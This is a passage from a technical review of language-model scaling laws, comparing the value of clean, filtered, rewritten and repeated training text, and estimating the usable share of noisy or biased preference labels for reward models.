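The law fits the two smaller sizes well, but at 10 billion tokens the penalty is 1.7 times what the law implies. To convert this into tokens, we can draw a curve of the form B/D^β + E through the three clean results and read off how much clean text would give the same loss as each corrupted dataset. The half-corrupted dataset of 1 billion tokens is worth 0.49 billion clean tokens, as expected, but the one of 10 billion is worth only about 3.4 billion. A straight line between the two nearest clean results on a logarithmic scale overstates the value of the larger dataset, and it still gives only 4.4 billion.

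Subramanyam and colleagues point out that at each data size the penalty rises almost linearly with Q^−γ − 1. This supports the way quality enters the formula at a fixed size, but it does not test whether the line flattens as fast as the law predicts when data grows. At the largest size, the line flattens less than the law predicts.

Systematic error is a likely cause. A model that has read many scrambled pages learns to expect a random token now and then, especially at the start of a page, before it can tell which kind of page it is reading. This raises its loss on clean text, and training on more scrambled pages will not remove the error. A separate curve fitted to the three half-corrupted results has a floor 0.09 higher than the clean one. If this floor is right, no amount of half-corrupted text would be worth more than about 60 billion clean tokens. That number is only an illustration,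 because the curve has three constants and fitting them uses all three results, leaving none to check it. Translation moved the other way, from 57 per cent of clean at 1 million pairs to 69 per cent at 2 million, but that range is too narrow to draw much from.

### When a single multiplier is enough

Quality can alter each of the three constants that describe how loss depends on data, and each has a different effect on the exchange rate. Let the loss from data be B₁/D^β₁ for clean text and B₂/D^β₂ + δ for worse text, where δ is extra loss that never goes away. Suppose first that δ is zero. The amount D₂ of worse text that matches D₁ clean tokens satisfies B₂/D₂^β₂ = B₁/D₁^β₁, and solving for D₂ and dividing by D₁ gives

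D₂/D₁ = (B₂/B₁)^(1/β₂) × D₁^(β₁/β₂ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, so the exchange rate is constant and multiplying D by a single number fully accounts for quality. If they differ, the rate changes by the same factor with every tenfold increase in data. With an exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.30, that factor is 10^0.11, or 1.29, so a rate of 2 at a billion tokens becomes about 4.3 at a trillion. If δ is above zero, no amount of the worse text is worth more than (B₁/δ)^(1/β₁) clean tokens. This ceiling is like the 400 random respondents in the election polls.

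Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, had already found all three effects in translation from English to German. They trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted

L = α × (1/D + C)^p

where D is in millions of pairs and C reflects the limited capacity of the model. While D is small enough for 1/D to be much larger than C, the loss falls as α/D^p.

Filtering left the exponent p unchanged. On a noisy web corpus, one common filter lowered α from 2.501 to 2.130, with p at 0.278 in both cases. When the amount of data was the limit, one filtered pair was therefore worth (2.501/2.130)^(1/0.278), or 1.8, unfiltered pairs. But C was higher for the filtered corpus (0.064 compared with 0.034), and for very large datasets, where capacity becomes the limit, the two corpora led to the same loss.

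Random damage to characters, words and sentence pairs also left p unchanged, but its effect depended heavily on which side of the pair was damaged. When the noise was in the English source, 1.5 noisy pairs matched one clean pair. When it was in the German target, which the model learns to write, it took 3.2 noisy pairs at first, and the loss could not fall below 1.98, compared with 0.87 for clean data. By the fitted constants, about a million clean pairs are enough to reach 1.98, so no number of pairs with noisy targets would be worth more than that. Noise in the source slowed learning, and noise in the target also changed what the model learned. This resembles the difference between selection on inputs and selection on outputs.

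Back-translation changed the exponent to about 0.19, compared with 0.28 for pairs translated by people. In this method, a second model translates genuine German sentences into English to make artificial pairs, and its mistakes depend on the sentence. With every tenfold increase in human translations, the number of artificial pairs needed to match each human translation roughly tripled. A better back-translation model improved α and C but not the exponent.

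### Measuring quality when nobody knows the corruption rate

Real web text does not come with a label that gives the corrupted share. Two years after the translation study, Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, tried to calculate the multiplier from the text itself. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with "effective training tokens",

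D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

and used it to predict accuracy on eight reasoning tests instead of loss. Diversity is high when a standard compression program can't shrink the text much. Syntheticity is high when another language model, Llama 2, finds the text easy to predict. From over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimated c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true accuracies.

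That correlation comes from the same runs that were used to fit the constants, and the constants are hard to believe. Because c₁ is negative, the formula gives repetitive text more weight than diverse text. If one corpus compresses to a third of its size and another to two fifths, each token of the first counts as 2.3 tokens of the second, other things being equal. A single sentence repeated endlessly would have a diversity near zero, and each of its tokens would count as about 166 tokens of the second corpus. That case is far outside the fitted data, but it shows that c₁ does not measure the value of diversity in general. Chang and colleagues' paraphrased corpus was both their least diverse and their most synthetic, and training made between about 10 and 48 passes over the datasets, so the study could not easily separate the effect of diversity from those of synthetic text and repeated training.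 The study was an early attempt to calculate effective tokens from the text, and its constants are of little use today.

Subramanyam and colleagues suggest a similar recipe for practitioners, which is to add up several measures of deficiency, weighted by importance or from preliminary tests, and set Q = e^−Δ, where Δ is the total. The law then contains Q^−γ, which is e^(γΔ), so doubling all the weights and halving γ leaves every prediction the same. A quality of 0.8 therefore means nothing without the weights used to compute it, whereas an exchange rate in clean tokens can be interpreted on its own.

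### Twenty-three versions of the web

Researchers can avoid assigning a quality score by fitting a separate scaling law to each corpus. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets made from one web crawl. Fourteen were made with filters that remove offensive pages, boilerplate or duplicates, or select pages by sentence length or by how many important pages link to them. For the other nine, a language model rewrote pages as polished articles, textbook chapters or questions and answers, which the researchers used alone or mixed with the original text. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, without repeating any text.

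They found that the exponents changed as well as the coefficients. Three of their fits make a convenient example because the loss floors are almost identical, between 1.41 and 1.43. For ordinary web text B is 4,202 and β is 0.321. For text rewritten entirely as questions and answers the values are 1,586 and 0.291, and for a mixture with one third rewritten they are 4,791 and 0.341. The formula for D₂/D₁ then gives the number of ordinary web tokens that match one token of each alternative:

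| Corpus | At 1 billion tokens | At 10 billion | At 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions and answers | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| One third questions and answers | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The comparison uses only the data term and ignores differences in the model-size term. On these figures, a developer who tested both corpora at 1 billion tokens would choose the fully rewritten one, which would be the wrong choice at 100 billion. Ardalani and colleagues report many such reversals in ranking and advise against ranking datasets by small experiments alone.

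The order of the datasets also depends on the test text. Rankings of the filtered datasets by a fitted constant had an average rank correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 between test sets. The correlation was much higher for the rewritten datasets, around 0.8 to 0.9 for the coefficients and exponents.

### How firm are the exponents?

The fitted curves for the two rewritten corpora cross at about 4 billion tokens, near the middle of the range from 100 million to 200 billion on a logarithmic scale. This crossing may be an artifact of the fit, because when two corpora give similar losses in the middle of the range, a small error in either slope is enough to make the curves cross there. An error that raises β also raises B, since a steeper line through the same point starts higher. Ardalani and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between B and β and interpret them as a tension within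 data quality, where an intervention that improves one constant makes the other worse. But fitting error would produce some of that correlation even if every corpus had the same true exponent.

The paper gives two different sets of β values for one corpus before and after deduplication. In one place β is 0.171 before and 0.174 after, which implies that the exchange rate between the two versions rises by 4 per cent for every tenfold increase in data. In another place β is 0.195 before and 0.239 after, which implies a rise of 70 per cent.

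Ardalani and colleagues examined the stability of their fits in an appendix. Across 299 combinations of training and test data, fitting the standard formula gave a floor near zero in 59 per cent of cases, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. When they tied the floor to an estimate of how unpredictable the test text is, that share fell to 3.3 per cent. The datasets still differed in both coefficients and exponents, which is the best evidence that at least some of these differences are real.

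Their largest claims need more support. Exact deduplication removed 17 per cent of the text and, according to the fitted curves, reduced the computing power needed for a given loss a hundredfold. If the duplicates had simply been worthless, each remaining token would be worth 1/0.83, or 1.2, tokens of the original corpus. To explain the rest of the reduction, the duplicates would have to do great harm to training. The curves also extend to 10^35 arithmetic operations, whereas the upper limits for the filtered datasets, 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, come to about 2 × 10^21, so the hundredfold figure is not a sound basis for a developer's budget.

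Theorists disagree about whether quality should affect the exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as context grows, and how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance. A filter or rewrite that alters these properties should alter the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent for data is always close to 1/3 in large, well-trained models. They attribute this to the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which slows progress in the same way whatever the data. Quality would then change only the coefficient, and the exchange rate would be the cube of the ratio of coefficients. A corpus with a 10 per cent lower coefficient would be worth 1/0.9³, or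 1.37, times as many tokens at every scale.

Liu and Gore show that exponents of 1/3 fit three existing families of models, including Chinchilla, but they did not vary data quality and leave that experiment to future work. They also accept that exponents can depend on the data early in training, where text statistics predict exponents of 0.14 to 0.19. The QualityPajama results are compatible with this. The filtered datasets, with runs of up to 40 billion tokens, mostly have exponents between 0.16 and 0.25, while the question-and-answer fits above, from runs of up to 200 billion tokens, have exponents between 0.29 and 0.34. Part of the apparent effect of quality on the exponent could therefore fade in longer runs.

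In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best practical support for a single multiplier. They ranked web text with automatic quality classifiers, divided it into six groups and gave every token in a group the same fixed value. That value is multiplied by e^−0.922 from each group to the next one down, so a token from the best 5 per cent of the text is worth 2.5 tokens from the next 15 per cent, or 6.3 from the 20 per cent after that. They fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the results of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15 per cent and a maximum of 0.96 per cent.

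In this formula the loss is proportional to the accumulated value of the data to the power −0.0441, so small errors in loss correspond to larger errors in the data's value. The average error corresponds to about 3.5 per cent of that value and the largest to about 24 per cent, which is still good for a constant multiplier. For 25 new mixtures at one model size, where the differences were small, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76. All the main mixtures were fairly similar, with at least 24 per cent of their tokens from the best group and none from the worst fifth of the web.

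A constant exchange rate therefore seems adequate for choosing between better and worse pages of ordinary web text over a moderate range of sizes. It works poorly when the damage changes what the model learns to write, as with noisy translation targets, or when a model produced part of the text, as with back-translation. A developer can tell which case applies by measuring the rate at two or more sizes, the largest as close as possible to the planned run. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the trade-off between quality and quantity also changes with scale once the best text is so scarce that the model has to train on it repeatedly.

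## Repeating good text against adding worse text

A developer with 25 billion tokens of excellent text and enough computing power to train on 200 billion can either train on the excellent text eight times or add worse text that the model has not seen. Exchange rates between good and bad pages compare them only on a first reading, so the developer also needs to know how much a second or an eighth reading is worth.

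### The value of a repeated token

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) expresses the value of a repeated token in fresh tokens. Suppose a model makes R passes over a corpus of U distinct tokens, training on D = RU tokens in total.

1. Train models of one size for a single epoch on different amounts of fresh text, and draw the curve of loss against the amount.
2. Train a model of the same size for R epochs on the U tokens, and note its loss.
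3. Find the point on the curve with the same loss. The amount of fresh text at that point is U_eq.
4. The first epoch accounts for U of these tokens. The rest, U_eq − U, is what the D − U repeated tokens contributed.

The fresh-token equivalence is the contribution per repeated token:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η compares repeated tokens with fresh tokens from the same source, using loss on held-out text as the error. If η is 1, repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones; if it is 0, they are worthless; and if it is negative, they do harm. Effective data transferred, an older measure of how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves, uses the same kind of curve.

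In one example, a model with about 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. A single epoch on 50 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0296. On the one-epoch curve, 1.0308 corresponds to 46.2 billion tokens, so η is (46.2 − 25)/(50 − 25), or 0.85. This estimate is imprecise because the curve is flat here. A change of 0.002 in the loss, about as much as two runs can differ by chance, could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

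Most of the evidence comes from a grid of 175 runs on web text. Chai and Xiong trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs, with total budgets of 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. At every budget, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Further epochs lost value, fastest when the budget was small. With eight epochs, η was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or below at 5.

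η is an average over all the repeated tokens, so each token in the last epoch is worth less than η fresh tokens. In a separate set of runs on 1 billion distinct tokens, η for a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.94 after two epochs and 0.59 after four. Two epochs were therefore worth 1.94 billion fresh tokens, and four were worth 2.77 billion. The third and fourth epochs together added only 0.83 billion, or about 0.42 of a fresh token for each token read.

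### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong call the number of epochs at which η falls to one half the critical epoch count, R_c. Their measurements roughly follow

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where N is the number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is 2.05 and R_c is 5.5. With 300, 300^0.24 is 3.93 and R_c is 10.6. The measured values were 4.0 to 5.3 for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula is slightly too generous at the low end. Model size made almost no difference once D/N was fixed.

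D includes repeated tokens, but a developer usually starts with a fixed stock of text. Substituting D = RU and solving for R gives R_c ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32. With 10 distinct tokens per parameter, a developer can train for 7.6 epochs before repeated tokens drop to half value.

### The cost of repeating instead of finding new text

A developer who could obtain more text has a different question, which is how much worse the model becomes if repeated tokens take the place of fresh ones. For this, Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with a single epoch on D fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte, followed

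extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

Here N includes the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up over half of the smallest model. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, four epochs leave 5 distinct tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.012. Sixteen epochs leave 1.25, so z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29, roughly 25 times as large.

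The formula also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition hurts large models more than small ones. If the amount of distinct text is fixed, a larger model has fewer distinct tokens per parameter and z rises. On 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion. An epoch count that works in a small experiment therefore works for a large model only if the amount of distinct text grows with the model.

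### Formulas that cannot represent harm

The standard treatment of repetition before this was an effective-data formula. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and replaced D in the Chinchilla law with

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

They estimated R* at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7U, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16U. The work is best known for finding that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. Their largest model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion.

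Chai and Xiong's results agree with this over the first few epochs. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives a loss penalty of only 0.02 bits per byte for five epochs, about 2 per cent of the loss, even though repeated tokens have by then lost about half their value. The penalty is small because loss changes slowly with the amount of data. The two studies disagree about later epochs. With R* at 15, the average repeated token would keep at least half its value until about the 25th epoch, compared with the 4th to the 12th in Chai and Xiong's grid.

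Their main objection, however, concerns the form of the equation, whatever the value of R*. An effective-data formula treats a repeated run as a fresh run on

U + η × (D − U)

tokens, with η between 0 and 1. At worst, η is 0 and the run counts as a single epoch on U tokens. The formula therefore cannot predict that a repeated run will end with a higher loss than one epoch on the same text.

Chai and Xiong had a one-epoch run on the same amount of distinct text for 80 of their repeated runs. Of those 80, 21 ended with a higher loss than the one-epoch run, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. These included all 15 runs with 16 epochs and at most 20 training tokens per parameter. Four more had eight epochs at 5 tokens per parameter. The last two had 16 epochs at 50 tokens per parameter and were only slightly worse than a single epoch.

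Fitting an effective-data formula to such runs also makes its predictions worse for other runs. To match the steep rise in loss, the fit raised the data exponent β to 1.04, from 0.19 in the one-epoch runs. The formula then predicted a loss of 1.79 for a one-epoch run that had reached 1.28. Its typical error over the whole grid was 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a Chinchilla law with a separate penalty that grows with z.

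Chai and Xiong also object to calculating the value of a repeat from a fitted law instead of a measured curve, because this turns small errors in loss into large errors in tokens. When they tried it on their own grid, the values from the fitted law showed no consistent trend with the training budget, although the values from measured curves clearly rose with it.

Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged the first problem. Their formula greatly underestimated the loss of runs that got worse midway, such as those with 44 epochs, and they wrote that it does not model harm from excess epochs. They expected suitable regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training text too closely, to prevent such harm. But Chai and Xiong's newer experiments used neither weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.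 Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay reduces the harm from repetition, so the exact constants will shift from one training recipe to another. The harm also appeared when Chai and Xiong used a second optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so it was not peculiar to their main one.

A formula with a penalty term can also be unreliable outside the range of data it was fitted to. Chai and Xiong fitted a formula with both diminishing returns and a penalty to runs on at least 1 billion distinct tokens, then applied it to datasets 5 to 20 times smaller. It predicted that 12 epochs would beat one, but 12 epochs did worse in all four tests.

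### The best filter depends on the training budget

If text loses value when repeated, good text seen for the tenth time may be worth less than mediocre text seen for the first time. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images with captions. They started with 128 million pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that keeps the 10 per cent in which caption and image agree best. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered-set model was on average 7.5 percentage points more accurate across 18 tasks than the unfiltered-set model. Beyond about 450 million pairs, when the filtered-set model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, the unfiltered set gave better results.

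Goyal and colleagues explained the reversal with a formula in which error falls as a power of the number of pairs seen, n^b, and each repetition brings b closer to zero. On a first pass, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. Once repetition has shrunk the best tenth's exponent by 44 per cent, a first pass over the fourth tenth lowers error more. The fitted curves reached that point after about four epochs. They used the curves for the separate tenths to predict the best filter for each training budget: the top 10 per cent for up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 per cent for 100 to 350 million, and the top 30 per cent beyond that. Models trained on the combined sets broadly confirmed the predictions.

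The crossing points do not carry over to language models. An image-caption model learns by comparing each image with the other captions in its batch, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and such models commonly train for 30 or 40 epochs. But developers of language models also need to know how long a model will train before they can choose a quality threshold.

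### Scarce text inside a stream of fresh text

Developers seldom repeat a whole corpus. They mix a small, valuable set with a large supply of ordinary text and repeat only the small set. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* examines this case with more than 2,000 training runs on models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The small set was either German, French or Swahili text mixed into English, or mathematics, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles or high-quality web pages mixed into general text.

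The number of repeats that gave the lowest loss on the scarce text rose with the training budget, typically reaching 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, the lowest loss on German came from making it 9.5 per cent of the training data for a 101-million-parameter model, but only 1.9 per cent for a 539-million-parameter model, which was trained for much longer. Larger models overfitted sooner, but their best loss on German was still lower.

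Chai and Xiong also tried repeating only part of the training text, but found every such mixture worse than fresh text. The results don't conflict, because Chai and Xiong could compare repeated web text with more web text of the same kind, whereas the German experiments had no more German to add, only English. Repeating a scarce set fifteen times can therefore be the best option even when a repeated token is worth far less than a fresh one. The figure of 15 to 20 repeats is also based on loss on German alone. The smallest model's average accuracy on English tests fell from 43.7 per cent with the mixture that was best for 50 million German tokens to 39.7 per cent with the mixture that was best for 1 billion, because the second mixture gave German a larger share.

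The mixture law counts the two kinds of text separately. Let D be the total number of training tokens and h the share that comes from a scarce set of U distinct tokens, so that the model sees the set r = hD/U times. Then

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + v × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

loss = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here v is the number of ordinary tokens that one scarce token is worth on first reading, and r₁ sets how quickly repeats lose value. The last term, γh, adjusts for the share. The researchers fitted all the constants to the runs.

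The formula for D_eff gives a simple rule for when to stop repeating scarce data. Raising h replaces an ordinary token with a repeated scarce one, which is worth v × e^(−(r − 1)/r₁) ordinary tokens. This helps until that value falls to 1, at r = 1 + r₁ × ln v. With invented values of v = 4 and r₁ = 12, the limit is 17.6 repeats. The rule leaves out the formula's last term, γh. That term clearly matters too, because the rule gives the same limit for every budget, whereas in the experiments the best number of repeats grew with the budget.

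When fitted to the first half of each training run, the law predicted the second half well for German, with a weighted R² of 0.95, and less well for quality-filtered text, with 0.71. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and one below 0 is worse than always guessing the average.) A formula modelled on that of Goyal and colleagues scored 0.72 for German and −0.64 for quality-filtered text. Choosing the mixture is harder than predicting the loss. Mixtures chosen using the law wasted a median of 26 per cent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in hindsight, while treating repeats as fresh text wasted 88 per cent.

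Chai and Xiong's objection also partly applies to this law. At a fixed budget, the law can predict harm from too many repeats, because they displace ordinary text. But if h stays fixed while training continues, D_eff can only grow, so the predicted loss can only fall. In the experiments, however, the loss on German fell and then rose again when a small set had a large share. A developer can therefore use the law to choose a mixture, but not to decide when to stop training.

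### A broader band or the top 1 per cent

The same study compared repeating the best text with adding worse text. The researchers used a classifier to rank web pages by quality, mixed different quality bands into unfiltered web text, and trained 100-million-parameter models on the mixtures. In the main comparison, the top 1 per cent contained 26 million tokens. The broader bands excluded these pages, so the comparison was between better text and a larger amount of worse text.

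For the first 5 billion training tokens, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss. After that, pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles did. At 30 billion tokens their loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent.

The case for broad filters is weaker than that gap suggests. The smallest share tested was 10 per cent of 30 billion tokens, which is about 115 passes over the 26 million tokens in the top 1 per cent. Showing those tokens only 15 to 20 times would have required a share of about 1.5 per cent, which the researchers didn't try. So the result shows that a broader band is better than repeating a tiny set more than a hundred times, but it is little evidence about moderate repetition.

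In the other comparisons, stricter filtering always did better when every band contained about 135 million tokens and was therefore repeated equally often. When each band was five times its original size, the broader band did better only after about 14 billion training tokens. At ten times the original size, the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile stayed ahead throughout. Filtering should therefore favor quality for as long as the good text lasts, and the threshold should drop as the number of repeats rises.

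### InfoLaw

InfoLaw, the formula from Liu and colleagues that gave each of six quality groups a constant value per token, also covers repetition. It adds up the information that the model gains from each group:

information = sum of f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

For each group, f is the value per token, M is the number of distinct tokens used and R is the number of passes over them. K is the total number of training tokens. The exponential makes each pass add less value than the one before. The rate λ grows with the logarithm of the model's computation per token, so the benefit of repeating a text runs out in fewer passes for larger models. Liu and colleagues included log K because without it the formula overestimated how well large models with large budgets would perform.

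One more pass over a group adds information in proportion to f × e^(−λR/log K). Since f falls by a factor of e^0.922 from one group to the next, the best group has dropped to the starting value of the second-best after

R = 0.922 × log K / λ

passes. At that point, it pays to bring in the second group. Liu and colleagues searched 100,000 random mixtures for the one with the lowest predicted loss. The table gives some of their results for a source of 500 billion tokens, of which the best 5 per cent is 25 billion. The last column follows from the shares.

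| Model size | Training tokens | From the best 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 200 billion | 93% | 7% | 1% | 7.4 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 19.8 |
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 62% | 38% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 15.8 |

The best mix for the developer with 25 billion excellent tokens and a budget of 200 billion therefore depends on the model's size. A small model should train on the excellent text about seven times and on almost nothing else, while a larger one should train on it about five times and take more than a third of its text from the next group.

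These recipes are mostly predictions. Liu and colleagues tested one, for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it beat the preset mixtures they compared it with. When they repeated the work on a second web corpus, they found almost the same drop in value between groups, 0.93 instead of 0.922, and an average prediction error of 0.24 per cent. But the runs behind the main fit made at most about 16 passes over the best group. As in other saturating formulas, information never decreases as R grows, so the formula can't identify a number of passes at which the model starts to get worse.

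### Showing a small alignment set many times

None of these studies repeated an alignment set or measured behaviour, so applying their results to alignment data takes some inference. The mixture experiments are the closest match, because adding safety text to midtraining also mixes a small dataset into ordinary text. Fifteen passes over Zhao and colleagues' 200-million-token safety corpus would take up 3 per cent of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage.

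General ability would probably suffer little. When Chai and Xiong repeated only a fraction f of the training text, the extra loss grew in proportion to f^1.63 × z^0.53, with z calculated for the repeated part alone. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, filling half the budget with text repeated eight times raised the loss by about 0.022 bits per byte. Extrapolating to fifteen passes over 200 million tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model gives an increase of about 0.002, the smallest difference they could reliably detect. This is a long extrapolation, so a developer should trust it only to a limited extent. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times significantly degraded the model.

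The greater risk is that the model could memorize the wording of the alignment examples and improve little on requests that are phrased differently. A model with 8 billion parameters and 200 million alignment tokens has one distinct token for every 40 parameters, far fewer tokens per parameter than in any of the grid runs. Alignment sets built from a few templates may be especially vulnerable, because repetition did the most harm on predictable text. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

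How the repeats are arranged also matters. Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats throughout training. Concentrating a fixed number of repeats on fewer samples also did slightly worse than spreading them over more. When Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass, the loss rose by 0.010 with four epochs but fell by 0.154 with sixteen. Paraphrasing alignment examples might have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test it.

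To find out whether repetition has gone too far, the developer needs test prompts that differ from the training examples. Comparing the loss on training text with the loss on new text is not enough. In one of the runs that repeated each portion in a row, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 even though the loss on new text rose.

Lowering the quality threshold is also riskier for alignment data than for web text. A model still learns something about language from a mediocre web page, but it learns the wrong behaviour from an example with the wrong answer. Noise in the German target sentences similarly changed what the translation models learned to write. For a set of a few thousand good examples, ten or fifteen well-spaced passes therefore seem a better first choice than adding doubtful examples. If the set needs fifty or a hundred passes to have any effect, the developer should write more examples.

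## Preference labels from a small pool of annotators

A developer can get more preference data by buying more labels from its existing annotators. About 40 contractors supplied the comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. How much another 100,000 labels from such a group would add depends on how correlated the errors in those labels are. Collecting thousands of labels from one annotator largely averages out that person's random mistakes, but not their tastes, which affect every label.

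### From a verdict to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model. The loss for each label is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to that label, given the difference between the two answers' scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has size 1 − p. If p is 0.95, the gradient is 0.05. If the annotator mistakenly chose the other answer, p is 0.05 and the gradient is 0.95, which is 19 times as large. Wrong labels therefore produce the largest gradients on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

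Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between adjacent answers determine the rest. When the pairs were shuffled together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The researchers then processed all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged the loss over them. Their dataset contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, all drawn from 33,000 rankings, one per prompt.

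In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/λ)

where r is the answer's score. Direct preference optimization turns this around. Solving for r gives λ × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. As Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, set out, the developer can put this expression into the loss above in place of the reward model's scores. The extra term cancels in the subtraction, and the language model learns from the pairs directly.

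Dividing the reward by λ magnifies small biases in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who come to prefer emotionally validating answers after long exposure to distressing material. If this affects 20 per cent of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The difference in reward changes by only 0.12, but with λ = 0.1 the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of 3.3 (e^1.2). That annotators change this way is an untested hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that many of them share.

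### Label noise and agreement

A yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability η is worth (1 − 2η)² clean labels. Developers rarely know η, but they can estimate it by having two annotators judge the same pairs and counting how often they agree. This estimate assumes that each pair has a right answer and that both annotators make errors independently at the same rate.

1. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is a = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η + 2η².
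2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = 1 − 4η + 4η².
3. The right-hand side is (1 − 2η)².

This gives

usable share = 2a − 1

Two annotators who choose labels by coin toss agree half the time, and their usable share is zero. At 63 per cent agreement, η is 24.5 per cent and the usable share is 0.26, so 100,000 labels are equivalent to 26,000 clean ones. At 73 per cent agreement, η is 16 per cent and the same 100,000 labels are equivalent to 46,000 clean ones.

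Both rates are close to historical figures. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. The 63 per cent comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes an early dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. However, it is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. With two different error rates the formula becomes

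2a − 1 = (1 − 2η₁) × (1 − 2η₂)

so the crowdworkers' labels have a usable share of 0.26 only if the researchers made just as many errors. If the researchers made none, it is 0.26², or 0.07. If the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, as researchers in an earlier study of summaries did, it is about 0.15. The comparison used only about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were harder to judge than usual.

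The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other half. They then agree on 75 per cent of pairs, and the formula gives a usable share of 0.5. That is right if the developer can identify and drop the pairs that were labelled at random. If not, the usable share is only 0.25.

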